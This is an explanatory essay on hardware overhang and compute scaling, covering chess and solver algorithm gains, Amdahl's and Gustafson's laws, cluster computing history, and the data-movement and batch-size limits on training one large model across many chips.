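An overhang is larger if better software can do more with existing hardware. In chess, hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC. To get this date, hippke had Stockfish 8 play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs, and matched each speed to the processors of a particular year. hippke put the overhang at a little over ten years at most, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

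A year later hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors instead of the general speed ratings used in the first version. This moved the date from 1994 to 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. Actual PC programs did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so the gap was still around ten years.

hippke also tried the reverse, running an old program on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version. Good PC processors had become only about eight times as fast in between. That eightfold gain closed 30–50% of the gap in playing strength, depending on which ratings hippke used, so better algorithms explained the other 50–70%. All the games were very fast ones, and the split might differ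 in longer games.

Extra computing power also improved chess play by less and less. Chess ratings are measured in Elo points, and Kasparov's was about 2,850. Halving the computing power lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 14 points at the highest speed that hippke tested, but by 335 points at the lowest. If general AI behaved the same way, the owner of a large overhang would gain more from running extra copies than from giving one copy more power.

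The 43-million-fold speed-up in production planning appears to come from a test described in Bixby (2017), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. In November 2002, the 1988 version of a program called CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve a planning problem with 1.6 million variables on a PC of the time. On the same kind of machine, the 1997 version took an hour and a half and the 2003 version took 59 seconds, a 43,500-fold improvement over the 1988 version. If hardware had become 1,000 times as fast since 1988, the 1988 version would have taken 82 years on a 1988 machine. The well-known figure of 82 years was therefore probably calculated from this test.

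It is also far from typical. Bixby reported little progress since 2004 in algorithms for linear programming, the class this problem belongs to. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found that hardware became about 20 times as fast over those two decades. Algorithms became about nine times as fast for linear programming, and about 50 times as fast for the harder problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The results varied widely from problem to problem, and Koch and colleagues thought these averages considerably understated the progress in algorithms, but both averages are far below 43,000.

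Neither chess nor production planning shows that the missing software arrives all at once. PC chess programs passed Kasparov's level after two decades of fairly steady improvement, so ten years of spare hardware never suddenly became useful. CPLEX, a solver used for production planning, improved 480-fold by 1997 and another 90-fold by 2003. But programmers in both fields started with a working program they could improve, which the builders of a human-level AI may not have.

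### Do developers leave hardware unused?

Critics of the sudden-takeoff argument expect AI to improve about as steadily as chess programs did. They argue that some company will build a larger model whenever it would earn more than it costs, so companies will have bought hardware for AIs that do a quarter of a researcher's work, and then half, before anyone has an AI that can do all of it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a version of this view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that steady progress can still be very fast.

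This view assumes that companies notice when larger models would be profitable. In July 2020, Andy Jones's post *Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that they had not noticed. The computation for GPT-3 cost about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, so any of them could have afforded to spend $1 billion on a model 100 to 1,000 times larger.

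Jones had mostly found unspent money, and there were far fewer spare machines than that money could have bought. By Jones's estimate, training GPT-3 within a year took chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. A project a hundred times larger would have taken a whole quarter's output, and several such projects would have exhausted the supply. Jones also warned that connecting 500,000 chips is a very different challenge from connecting 500.

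The giant projects that Jones expected within months did not appear. Nine months later, in the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". Jones still believed that companies could afford far larger projects, but had underestimated how hard it would be to convince the people who controlled the budgets. Gwern, a writer on AI, explained in the same discussion that Google's AI teams did not share OpenAI's belief that simply enlarging a model would keep improving it. Two years later, Gwern thought the teams had moved "enormously" towards that belief.

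Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years and a thousandfold increase nearly five. The largest training runs in 2025 used 10^26 FLOP, about 300 times as much as GPT-3. Jones was right that companies could pay for such models, but it took them years to do so. This pace supports the continuous view, although the delay shows that companies can put off a scale-up they can afford while their executives doubt that it will work.

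Capital spending has since closed much of the gap. By Jones's rough figures, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together invested about $60 billion in 2020. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet planned to invest up to about $595 billion in 2026. Both totals include spending on things other than AI. Another tenfold increase would bring the three companies' spending to about $6 trillion a year, or 6% of a world economy that Davidson put at $100 trillion. A hundredfold increase would bring it to more than half of the world economy.

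A developer could still use more of the existing chips to train one model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Running for 100 days at 40% of full speed, those chips could do about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 70 times the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, but a single run could use that much only if all the chips could work on the same model.

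### Cheaper chips or more of them?

Most of the growth in training computation came from higher spending. Davidson cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled every two and a half years, or grown about 32% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much computing power after ten years. Training computation growing 4.4-fold a year increases about 2.7 million-fold over the same period, so spending on the largest runs must have risen about 170,000-fold to make up the difference.

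Developers spent the money on more chips and on using them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth rate among the ten largest models to the number of chips, and 48% among the five largest. A separate Epoch AI analysis attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. The TPU shipments show a similar pattern over a single quarter. The number of chips rose by about 65% to 800,000 while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip became only about 20% more powerful.

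Longer runs cannot add much more training compute. Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months is not worthwhile, and expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. To keep compute growing at the same rate, they would then have to add chips to each run faster than before, either by building larger clusters more quickly or by spreading one run over several clusters.

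## When do many cheap computers add up to one large one?

Adding chips has been the biggest source of growth in the largest training runs. It helps only if many chips can together do the work of one much faster chip, and engineers disagreed about whether they could long before anyone trained a large neural network. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, was sceptical, responding to "prophets" who had predicted for over a decade that real progress would come only from connecting many computers.

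Amdahl estimated that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs did "housekeeping", such as moving and organising data, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be serial work, so extra processors would not shorten it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would leave 20% of the original work serial, so a program could run at most five times as fast, however many processors shared the rest. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the speed of one processor.

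### Amdahl's law

The paper contains no equations, but engineers later turned its argument into a formula that they call Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on one machine. A share s of that time is serial work, and the remaining 1 − s divides perfectly among N machines. The serial part still takes s, and the rest now takes (1 − s)/N. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

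speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If one hour of a 100-hour job is serial, a thousand machines can finish the other 99 hours of work in about six minutes, so the whole job takes an hour and six minutes. That is about 91 times as fast as one machine, but 999 of the machines are idle for most of that time. Adding machines can't shorten the serial hour, so the speed-up can never exceed 100. Adding machines also brings diminishing returns. The first 100 give a speed-up of 50, the next 900 add 41, and another 9,000 add only 8.

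Amdahl also made an economic argument. Data on the computers of the time suggested that performance rose with the square of cost, a pattern called Grosch's law, so a machine that cost twice as much did four times the work. He estimated that two processors sharing one memory needed 2.2 times the hardware of one and delivered 1.8 times the performance. At those prices, many cheap machines were a bad purchase even for work that divided easily.

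### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The three programs simulated stress in a beam, waves on a surface and the unstable flow of a fluid. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of their work was serial, and Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200 for programs like these. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA technical report, newspapers and the journal *Science* suggested that the Sandia team had disproved a basic law of computing.

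Gustafson's team had made the problem larger as it added processors. Gustafson observed that hardly anybody buys a larger machine to run the same problem. Scientists with more processors use a finer grid or add more detail to the physics, and they wait about as long for the answer as before. He therefore proposed holding the running time constant instead of the problem size. Loading the program and reading the data take about as long for a large problem as for a small one, so the processors can share nearly all the extra work.

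Let s′ be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. One processor alone would need s′ + (1 − s′)N to do the same job, which gives

scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1)s′

Suppose a job takes an hour on 1,000 machines and 1% of that hour, or 36 seconds, is serial. A single machine would need the same 36 seconds plus 1,000 times the remaining 59.4 minutes, about 990 hours in all. The speed-up is therefore 990, compared with 91 under Amdahl's law.

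The "1%" measures different things in the two calculations, as *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out. Amdahl's formula uses the serial share of the running time on one machine, while Gustafson's uses the serial share of the running time on all the machines together. In the example, the 36 serial seconds are only about 0.001% of the 990 hours that one machine would need. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 990, so the two laws agree when they describe the same job.

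Amdahl's limit applies to a buyer who needs one fixed result sooner. A buyer who can use a bigger result in the same time may avoid it, but the serial part can grow with the problem too. In many simulations, halving the distance between grid points in three dimensions creates eight times as many points and requires twice as many time steps. Eight times as many machines can handle the extra points, but the steps must run one after another, so the run takes twice as long.

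### The cost of communication

Both formulas treat communication as free. In practice, the time to send a message is roughly

time = latency + size / bandwidth

Fast Ethernet, a cheap network of the 1990s, carried 100 million bits a second. A 20-kilobyte message took 1.6 milliseconds, plus the latency. If the latency was 0.1 milliseconds, a 100-byte message took 0.108 milliseconds, almost all of it latency, so ten times the bandwidth would hardly have helped. The formula also leaves out the time a processor spends preparing and receiving each message. Martin, Vahdat and colleagues treated this overhead as a separate quantity in *Effects of Communication Latency, Overhead, and Bandwidth in a Cluster Architecture* (1997), and built a cluster in which they could vary latency, overhead and bandwidth independently.

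Adding machines to a job can slow it down, because the machines have to communicate. Suppose each step of a calculation takes one machine a second, and before the next step one machine must send 20 kilobytes to every other. If it sends the messages one after another and each takes 0.0016 seconds, N machines need 1/N seconds for the arithmetic and 0.0016 × (N − 1) seconds for the messages. The total is lowest with 25 machines, which work about 13 times as fast as one. Beyond that, each new machine adds more time in messages than it saves in arithmetic. With 625 machines, a step takes one second, the same as with a single machine.

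Better software can move this limit. Machines that already have the data can pass it on, so that the number of machines holding it doubles in each round and ten rounds reach 1,000 machines. Some networks also offer multicast, which delivers one message to every machine at once. Southwest Research Institute's *Collective Communication Optimization in Beowulf Clusters* found that multicasts took nearly the same time however many machines were listening, while the usual series of separate messages quickly fell behind. In the example, the speed-ups are:

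| How the data spreads | 25 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message after another | 13 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Machines pass it on | 21 | 47 | 59 |
| Multicast | 24 | 86 | 385 |

The total FLOP/s in each column is the same from top to bottom.

### How much must the parts communicate?

| Kind of work | What the parts exchange | Effect of 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | nothing until the end | about 1,000 times as many trials |
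| Web queries | a short request and a short answer | nearly 1,000 times as many queries |
| Physical simulation | values at the borders, at every time step | depends on the network and the size of each part |
| Strictly sequential calculation | the whole result, at every step | no gain on a single calculation |

Computer scientists call work that splits into independent tasks "embarrassingly parallel". Course slides from TU Delft give the example of Monte Carlo analysis, in which a program repeats a calculation many times with random inputs and collects the results. Running separate copies of an AI on unrelated tasks also qualifies.

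In a physical simulation, each machine usually handles one block of space and needs values from just outside its borders. A machine with a block of 100 × 100 × 100 points computes a million points at each step and sends about 60,000 border values. If 1,000 machines split that block, each computes 1,000 points and sends about 600 values. Each machine does a thousandth of the arithmetic but sends a hundredth of the data, so communication takes up a larger share of each step. Gustafson's approach avoids this by adding a new block with each machine, so all the blocks stay large. Training one neural network presents a similar difficulty because the chips must combine their results at every step.

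Real problems are also less regular than a grid of equal blocks. Amdahl listed uneven boundaries, mixed materials and effects that spread at different speeds, all of which leave some processors waiting for others. He estimated that such irregularities cut the performance of a parallel machine by a factor of roughly three to ten.

In a strictly sequential calculation, such as a language model writing a single essay, each step depends on the one before, so extra machines can only run other calculations at the same time.

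### Four systems built from mass-market parts

| System | Hardware | Price | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beowulf, 1996 | 16 PC processors | $50,000 | 10^9 FLOP/s |
| Google search, 2003 | over 15,000 PCs | about $3,200 for a comparable PC | thousands of queries a second |
| Condor, 2010 | about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles and 168 GPUs | $2 million | 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Folding@home, 2020 | 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores | donated | 10^18 FLOP/s |

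In 1994 NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center wanted a $50,000 workstation that could do a billion FLOP/s (Cohen 1999, *Computing with Beowulf*). Thomas Sterling and Don Becker linked 16 PC processors with ordinary Ethernet and ran them on Linux, a free operating system. This first Beowulf cluster reached 50 million FLOP/s on real programs, a twentieth of the goal. In 1996 two other groups reached a billion FLOP/s in simulations of the universe, using newer processors and a network ten times as fast.

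Beowulf clusters did especially well on work that needed few messages between machines. A later cluster at Goddard, the HIVE, had 128 processors and cost $210,000. It took 1.4 hours to divide a large satellite image into regions, while 512 processors of a Cray supercomputer took 1.8 hours. The HIVE's processors had more fast memory nearby, and the program required little communication between them. The physicist Michael Gross used the HIVE to test 96 models of the universe, one on each processor. The run took a little over a day, and he estimated that his workstation would have needed three months.

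Clusters also required much programming work that the price of the PCs did not include. Ridge, Becker and colleagues wrote in *Beowulf* that cheap networks had long latencies and modest bandwidth, so programmers had to give each processor something to calculate while its messages travelled. They considered this much harder than writing an ordinary program. Two laboratories that simulated gravity also chose some of the fastest networks on the ordinary market, because every star or galaxy in such a simulation pulls on the others. In larger clusters, a few processors would always be out of order, and Cohen quotes a Beowulf builder who said that there were no good tools for monitoring them.

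A search engine can divide even a single query among many machines. As Barroso, Dean and Hölzle explained in *Web Search for a Planet* (2003), Google split its web index into shards, each covering a random selection of pages. It sent each query to one machine per shard. Those machines searched without contacting each other, and merging their results took little work. More shards made each query faster, and more copies of each shard let Google answer more queries at once. Since the speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of machines, Google could buy whichever processors gave the most performance per dollar, even if each one was slow.

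In late 2002, a rack of 88 PCs with 176 processors cost about $278,000, while a high-end server with eight processors cost about $758,000. The rack cost roughly $1,600 per processor and the server $95,000, the reverse of what Grosch's law predicts. Much of the server's extra cost was for fast internal links and reliability, neither of which Google's search needed.

Power and cooling cost about $1,500 a month for each rack, or $54,000 over three years, about a fifth of the purchase price. The racks also drew at least 400 watts per square foot, but typical commercial data centres could supply only 70 to 150, so the racks needed special cooling or extra space. Google kept several copies of each shard, so when a machine broke, the system lost a little capacity but no part of the index. Google's programmers wrote the software that handled these failures. Because the machines were identical, looking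 after 1,000 cost little more than looking after 100. Barroso and colleagues thought large shared-memory machines were still worth their price for work with little computation per message, or with communication patterns programmers couldn't predict.

**The PlayStation cluster.** In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer called Condor from PlayStation 3 game consoles. Littell (2010), in *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer*, reported 1,760 consoles, while Graham (2010), in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*, reported 1,716. The laboratory planned to use Condor to sharpen radar images and recognise patterns. Condor also read 20 pages of text a second, and could restore words and sentences with about 99.9% accuracy when 20–30% of the characters were missing. Such work suits separate consoles because each can process different pages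 or parts of an image.

Mark Barnell, who directed the project, first said equivalent machines would have cost 10 to 20 times as much. Weeks later he said the cheapest comparable supercomputers cost $50–80 million, or 25 to 40 times Condor's price. Neither comparison is quite fair, since he also said that the laboratory had chosen the hardware to match particular programs and that general-purpose supercomputers could run some programs that Condor might not. Condor used less than a tenth as much power as comparable machines, but its programmers had to adapt their work to the console's unusual processor, and each console had only 256 megabytes of main memory. GamesRadar's *US Air Force builds super-computer out of PS3s* reports that the engineers also had to get an older model directly from Sony, because the newer one could not run Linux.

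**Folding@home** uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. Its founders found a way to replace one long simulation with many short ones. A single simulation has to run in sequence, because the position of every atom depends on where it was a moment earlier. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) describes processors that could simulate only about one nanosecond of movement a day, so a few microseconds would take decades.

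Suppose a protein changes shape at a random moment, on average once every 10 microseconds. One processor would need about 27 years to simulate 10 microseconds. A thousand processors that each simulate 10 nanoseconds cover the same total in ten days, and they have about a 63% chance of catching at least one change. This works only if the change itself takes less than 10 nanoseconds. For slower changes, researchers start new simulations from the shapes that earlier ones reached, and combine the results into a map of the shapes and the chances of moving between them. They still have to run these batches one after another.

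In 2020 the project turned to the virus that causes COVID-19. It grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2020). Together the devices simulated a tenth of a second of protein movement. They contacted the project's servers only at the start and end of each piece of work, which took from tens of minutes to a few days.

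Zimmerman and colleagues put the peak at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, five times the peak of Summit, the fastest conventional supercomputer of the time. They estimated this by counting the devices active over three days and multiplying by a cautious guess at the speed of each. They assumed 1.67 × 10^12 FLOP/s for a GPU, or 3.53 × 10^12 counting the operations that an ordinary processor would need for the same work. The total reaches 10^18 only with the larger figure, and the smaller one gives about half as much. Summit could also run tightly linked simulations that would have been unworkable over home internet connections.

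Folding@home didn't pay for the devices it used, but running them still cost money for electricity. At an illustrative 150 watts each, the GPUs alone would have drawn 42 megawatts. Volunteers could also switch their machines off at any time, so the project needed work that it could easily reassign to other volunteers. Its researchers had spent twenty years developing algorithms for this.

### When is a total in FLOP/s meaningful?

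A supercomputer's speed depends on the task, even when the machine has an expensive network. The Chinese machine LineShine leads the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a large set of equations. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports a speed of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on that test, using 13.8 million processor cores. That is about 80% of the machine's theoretical peak, according to TOP500 (2026). On another test, HPCG, LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, only 1% of its Linpack speed. Like many physical simulations, HPCG does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from their own memory and from other machines.

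The choice of test can also change how machines rank. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ranks third, although it is not among the five fastest on Linpack. On other work, a machine's speed can be much closer to its Linpack speed. Avalon, a $313,000 Beowulf cluster of the late 1990s, did 48.6 billion FLOP/s on Linpack and 29.6 billion in a simulation of molecules.

Adding up the FLOP/s of separate machines gives a fair idea of what they can do together under these conditions:

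1. Very little of the work is serial. By Amdahl's formula, N machines reach about half their combined speed when the serial share is 1/N. For 10,000 machines, that is 0.01%.
2. Each machine computes for much longer than it spends sending and waiting for messages.
3. Each machine has enough memory for its part of the work.
4. The job can survive the loss of a machine. If each machine fails once in three years on average, a fleet of 10,000 has about nine failures a day. A job that needs every machine at once must go back to its last saved results each time.
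5. The software can run on all the machines and keep them equally busy.

A cluster can meet these conditions and still be a poor purchase if its software is inefficient. McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015), in *Scalability! But at what COST?*, compared published systems for processing large datasets with a competent program on a single processor core. Many of the systems needed hundreds of cores to beat it, and some never did. In one comparison, two systems each took about four minutes on 128 cores to find the connected groups in a network of Twitter users. A single core took two and a half minutes, or 15 seconds with a better method.

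## What limits the number of chips that can train one model?

Training a large neural network is one job split over many chips. In each step of training a language model, the chips run a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and work backwards to calculate the gradient, which is how each parameter should change. The chips must update the parameters before the next step can begin, so extra chips can only make a step shorter or let it handle a larger batch.

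### Four ways to divide a step

Data parallelism is the simplest way to split training across chips. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch, and the groups add up their gradients at the end of the step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that each group must receive about two numbers per parameter in each step, however many groups there are. Meta trained Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 chips in 128 such groups, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At two bytes per number, each group would receive 1.6 terabytes per step, or about 13 gigabytes per chip. A link that carries 400 gigabits per second would take about a quarter of a second to deliver each chip's share. Chips can send much of this data while they are still calculating, but the step can't end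 until the slowest group has finished.

Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication over several chips. After every one or two multiplications, the chips must combine their partial results before any of them can continue. Because this requires more frequent communication than any other method, developers use tensor parallelism mainly between chips with very fast links, such as the eight that Nvidia's NVLink connects within one server.

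In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its output to the group with the next layers. The messages are small, but later groups have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. They shrink it by cutting the batch into smaller pieces, so that the first group can start on a new piece while the next group handles the last one. With p groups and m pieces, the idle share is

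bubble = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

When eight groups of chips process a whole batch in turn, each group is idle 88% of the time. Splitting the batch into eight pieces cuts this to 47%, and splitting it into 64 cuts it to 10%. A newer schedule fills the gaps with calculations that earlier groups don't need immediately, and can eliminate the idle time. But small pieces have a drawback, because each chip must fetch its parameters from memory again for every piece.

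Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only one or a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so in every layer the chips must send tokens to the right experts and collect the results. If many tokens need the same expert, the other chips wait for the chip that holds it.

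Developers combine these methods, and multiplying the number of splits from each method gives the number of chips. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that large clusters move the least data when developers increase all the splits together. With 16 times as many chips, a developer would double the data and pipeline splits and quadruple the tensor split.

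The physical layout of the chips also matters. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network that joins more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Latency is 7 times as high between nearby racks as within one rack, 15 times as high between zones of a building, and 30 times as high between buildings. Meta's engineers therefore keep each copy of the model within one building or zone and exchange only gradients over the longest links.

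Each chip also needs enough work to keep it busy. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. Multiplying two tables of numbers keeps the chip fully busy only if each table has at least about 900 rows and 900 columns. Splitting a fixed model and batch over more chips eventually makes the pieces smaller than that.

### The critical batch size

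A larger batch gives each chip more to do, but has diminishing returns. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains why. The gradient from one batch is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. With a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step nearly twice as useful. Once the estimate is accurate, a larger batch takes more computation but barely changes it.

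They described the trade-off with a formula:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps training takes to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples it uses. S_min is the fewest steps it could take with enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples it could use with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

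McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition and the video game Dota 2. By measuring noise in the gradient, they could predict the largest useful batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. That size ranged from tens of thousands of images to millions of moments of play. It grew as a model improved during training, and model size had little effect on it except through performance.

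In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues trained hundreds of language models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) had found almost the same exponent, 0.47, with a different training method. If batches grow with the square root of the data, the number of steps does too. A model that trains on 100 times as many tokens can use batches ten times as large, but it still needs ten times as many steps.

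The critical batch size also changes during a training run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it in OLMo language models with one billion and seven billion parameters, and found that it began near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. With small batches at first and larger ones later, the smaller model reached a slightly better result than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula for the batch size that gives the best model from a fixed number of tokens. This batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.566 and, again, doesn't depend on the size of the model. A developer doesn't need to match it exactly, because batch sizes across a roughly fourfold range waste at most 5% of the computation.

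DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, now uses batches well above this optimum. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports training on 45 trillion tokens, with 100.6 million in each batch. For a 45-trillion-token run, Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of about 36 million tokens. The formula comes from much smaller runs, so it may be inaccurate at this scale. DeepSeek also used Muon, a newer method of updating parameters, which Schaipp notes can handle larger batches. Or DeepSeek may have accepted some wasted computation to finish sooner.

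### How fast could a run finish with unlimited chips?

A developer who trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens, with 2 × 10^7 tokens in each batch, needs a million steps. If each step takes at least two seconds, the run lasts at least two million seconds, or about 23 days, however many chips the developer buys.

If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a step takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, at roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. An H100 running at 40% of its full speed does 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 15,000 of them finish the arithmetic in two seconds. Adding another 15,000 would not shorten the run, because each step takes at least two seconds however many chips are used. This minimum is the serial part in Amdahl's law.

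The developer could use the extra chips for larger batches instead. If 20 million tokens is the critical batch size, McCandlish and colleagues' formula gives:

| Tokens per batch | Tokens needed | Steps | Days at 2 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.1 × 10^13 | 5.5 million | 127 |
| 20 million | 2 × 10^13 | 1 million | 23 |
| 200 million | 1.1 × 10^14 | 550,000 | 13 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 500,000 | 12 |

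Going from 20 million to 200 million tokens a batch saves ten days but takes 5.5 times as much computation.

The two-second minimum is an assumption, and the physical minimum is much lower. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work, assumes a delay of nine microseconds for each matrix multiplication and the message that follows it. A model with 120 layers and two multiplications per layer, run forwards and then backwards, has 480 such delays in a row. They add up to 4.3 milliseconds, and a million steps of that length would take 72 minutes.

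Real steps take far longer because the chips have so much arithmetic to do and data to move. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step took about 20 seconds on a Meta cluster of nearly 100,000 chips. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed about 447,000 steps, which would take 104 days at 20 seconds each and about ten days at two seconds each. Developers can therefore still shorten steps a lot by adding chips, if the network can move data fast enough.

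### When does data movement become the limit?

Finding this limit by experiment would take millions of chips, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator. For a training run of a given size, it calculates the model's shape, the batch size and the number of tokens from published scaling laws, using about 20 tokens per parameter. It then tries every way of dividing the work to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. The simulator accounts for each chip's speed and memory, and for the links within and between servers.

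Up to a point, a training run that needs ten times as much computation needs about ten times as many chips to finish in the same time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the limit where chips fall below 80% of the efficiency that a single chip can sustain. For H100s, they put that limit at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for ordinary models and 7 × 10^28 for sparse ones. A developer can still train larger models beyond it, but each unit of computation costs more. If data movement is the bottleneck, efficiency falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips do about four times as much work.

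Latency eventually stops growth completely. The serial delays in each step, multiplied by the number of steps, must fit into the time available for training. This gives

N ≤ t × B / (80 × L × d)

where N is the number of parameters, t is the training time, B is the batch size in tokens, L is the number of layers and d is the delay for each multiplication. The 80 comes from four delays per layer and 20 tokens per parameter. With three months, four million tokens, 120 layers and nine microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Past this "latency wall", further chips contribute nothing.

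Better hardware would move the end of efficient scaling, but bandwidth and latency have to improve together:

| Hardware | Efficient scaling ends at (ordinary models) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers on a standard network | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |

Some of this hardware already existed in 2024. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that Nvidia's systems with fast links between servers could allow efficient training up to about 10^30 FLOP. Latency is harder to reduce, and since 2017 it has improved more slowly than any other important measure of these chips.

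Changes in training could help more than changes in hardware. In a simplified version of the model, the limits on the size of a training run rise with the square of (batch size × training time / number of layers), so doubling the batch size quadruples the largest run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main results assumed that batch size grows slowly, in proportion to training compute to the power 1/6. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* measured faster growth, which would let efficient scaling continue to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A rule that DeepSeek published in 2024 has batch size growing faster still and raises the limit to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that rather optimistic. Shallower, wider models would also help, though there is little research on how much performance they would lose.

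The simplified version also assumed batches of four million tokens, the size Epoch AI gives for GPT-3 and Falcon-180B. DeepSeek's batches in 2026 were 25 times as large, which alone would raise the limits 625-fold. The real gain is smaller because, at 20 tokens per parameter, DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens would suit a model of more than two trillion parameters, and a smaller model trained on that much data takes more steps for the same amount of computation. The simulator is also too optimistic in that it leaves out chip failures and assumes that every expert in a sparse model gets an equal share of the work.

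If the largest training runs have kept growing at their past rate since 2025, they reached about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about 2029. In 2024, Epoch AI expected runs to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in around three years, but it started from a largest known run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and assumed four- to fivefold growth a year, which implies about four years.

### How much of a cluster does useful work?

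Engineers measure efficiency by model FLOP utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. Training Llama 3 reached 43% on 8,000 chips and 41% on 16,000. Meta kept the total batch the same size, so each group of chips had fewer tokens to process when there were more groups. The small drop in utilisation suggests that communication was not yet a serious obstacle at that scale.

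Some recent runs have much lower utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow steps after each restart. The B300's theoretical speed is 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, more than twice an H100's. At 18%, each chip did about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, roughly the same as an H100 training Llama 3. Weighting chips by theoretical speed would therefore have greatly overstated what the newer cluster could do on this job.

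Differences between types of model may explain part of the gap, since sparse models do less arithmetic for the data they move. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared sparse designs on a small cluster. One design learned more per FLOP for much of the run, but another got about 1.2 times as much computation from the same hardware, so it came out ahead over a longer run. Developers can recover some efficiency by designing a model to suit their machines.

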